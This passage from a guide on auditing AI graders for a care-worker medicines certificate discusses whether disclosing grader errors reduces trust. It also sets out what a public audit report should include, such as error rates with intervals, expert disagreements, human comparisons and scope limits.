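Buyers can make it harder for their staff to accept a certificate without reading it. An agency's hiring form could require the manager to copy down the false-pass rate, the version of the grader and the date of the audit. This takes about a minute and shows the manager if any of the three is missing. Copying the rate won't help much if the manager doesn't know whether 5% is good or bad, so the agency should print the highest rate it accepts beside that box.

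### Whether publishing errors costs trust

Operators have a fair case against publishing their graders' errors. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) found that people who saw an AI's weaknesses early in an exercise underestimated its performance and relied on it less. If one operator reports 14 false passes and a rival reports nothing, employers may choose the rival. They may even go back to human examiners who make more mistakes but have never counted them, which could leave patients less safe.

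Some of the trust that people lose was misplaced. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes an AI whose stated confidence was too high. When the researchers helped people notice this, average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the study's scale. People were correcting for the AI's overconfidence, though an operator might see the drop as damage.

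*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how disclosure affects decisions. Participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Without information about the systems' quality, participants used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were.

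Some participants could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which also affected how well it worked. They delegated about as often as before but chose better systems, and the gain offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But people used the accuracy figures less well when most systems were bad.

Another group saw both measures. They avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have. So publishing errors helped people reject bad systems, but people still underused good ones even with complete information. That seems acceptable for a certificate that protects patients, since employers usually do more harm by accepting a bad grader than by avoiding a good one.

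Operators can't be relied on to disclose their errors voluntarily. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a theoretical paper, shows why a certifier with no competitors may not want a reputation for perfect accuracy. Greater accuracy attracts good applicants but can drive away weak ones, who also pay fees. Past a certain level of accuracy, the certifier earns more by being less informative. Competition helps if each applicant seeks only one certificate, but can make the problem worse if applicants collect several.

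Requiring every operator to publish the same figures would remove most of the disadvantage of reporting honestly. Until a regulator or accreditor requires this, large buyers can ask all competing schemes for the same figures and treat any missing figure as over the ceiling.

An auditor can also test whether the report informs people or just frightens them. Suppose 400 care managers each read about either a good grader or a bad one. Among those who read the operator's brochure, 80% would accept certificates from the grader, whether it was the good one or the bad one. Among those who read the audit report, 72% would accept certificates from the good grader and 20% from the bad one. The report lowers trust in the good grader by eight points, but it helps managers tell the two apart. If it had lowered trust in both equally, the auditor would need to rewrite it.

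### What to put in the public report

The first sentence should give the result that a relying party can use. For the medicines exam, it might read, "Of every 1,000 certificates issued in 2027, about 9 went to people who should have failed." Readers may confuse a false-pass rate of 3.5% with 35 wrong certificates in every 1,000, so the auditor should give the number of wrong certificates per 1,000 before any rates.

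The report should then state the claim in the words of the scoping sheet. Next, it should state who appointed the auditor and who paid, because people's trust in a seal depends so much on who is behind it.

The error rates need intervals and a finding for each ceiling. Suppose the auditor drew 2,030 decisions at random and the experts agreed on 2,000 of them:

| After staff review | Result | 95% interval | Ceiling | Finding |
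|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | 3.5% (14 of 400) | 2.1–5.8% | 5% | Too little evidence to tell |
| False-fail rate | 7.0% (112 of 1,600) | 5.9–8.4% | 10% | Met |
| Wrong-certificate share | 0.9% (14 of 1,502) | 0.6–1.6% | 2% | Met |

An operator would naturally advertise the last two rows and leave out the first. The contract can require the operator to include all the findings and a link to the report whenever it quotes any of them.

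The experts' disagreements belong directly below the table. The experts couldn't agree on 30 answers, 18 of which the scheme had passed. If all 30 should have failed, the false-pass rate would be 32 out of 430, or 7.4%, which is above the ceiling. Leaving this out would make the result look more certain than it is, and an opponent who found it later could fairly accuse the auditor of hiding it.

Readers also need a human comparison. For the medicines exam, the auditor could have an ordinary examiner, who took no part in setting the reference grades, mark the same answers. If that examiner passes 24 of the 400 unfit candidates, readers can see that the AI grader's 14 wrongful passes are no cause for alarm, but if the examiner passes only four, the operator has a problem. Before seeing the marks, the auditor must commit to publishing the comparison whatever the result.

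The next part lists what the audit didn't cover, in terms a manager would recognise:

- The audit did not test whether certificate-holders give medicines safely in a patient's home.
- It does not apply to version 2.5 or any later version of the grader.
- It included only 35 dictated answers, too few to give a separate error rate.

Vague warnings that "no audit can be perfect" can't replace this list, because the manager can't use them to decide whom to supervise more closely.

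The operator's reply should have a length limit and appear in full beside the auditor's response. Suppose the operator disputes three of the 14 false passes, and a new expert who hasn't seen the earlier grades rejects all three objections. Readers should learn about both the dispute and its outcome. If the operator instead accepts the errors, it should state in its reply when it will fix the grader and what will happen to the 14 people's certificates.

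A summary of one or two pages is enough for most relying parties, with the full table of grades, the sampling method and the experts' rubric in an appendix for anyone who wants to check the work. The auditor should leave out candidates' names, sealed answers and the exact wording of any trick that fools the grader.

The web page needs a status line at the top that the auditor, not the operator, can change. If the operator replaces version 2.4 in March, the line should read "This audit does not cover the version now in use" from that day until someone has tested the new version.
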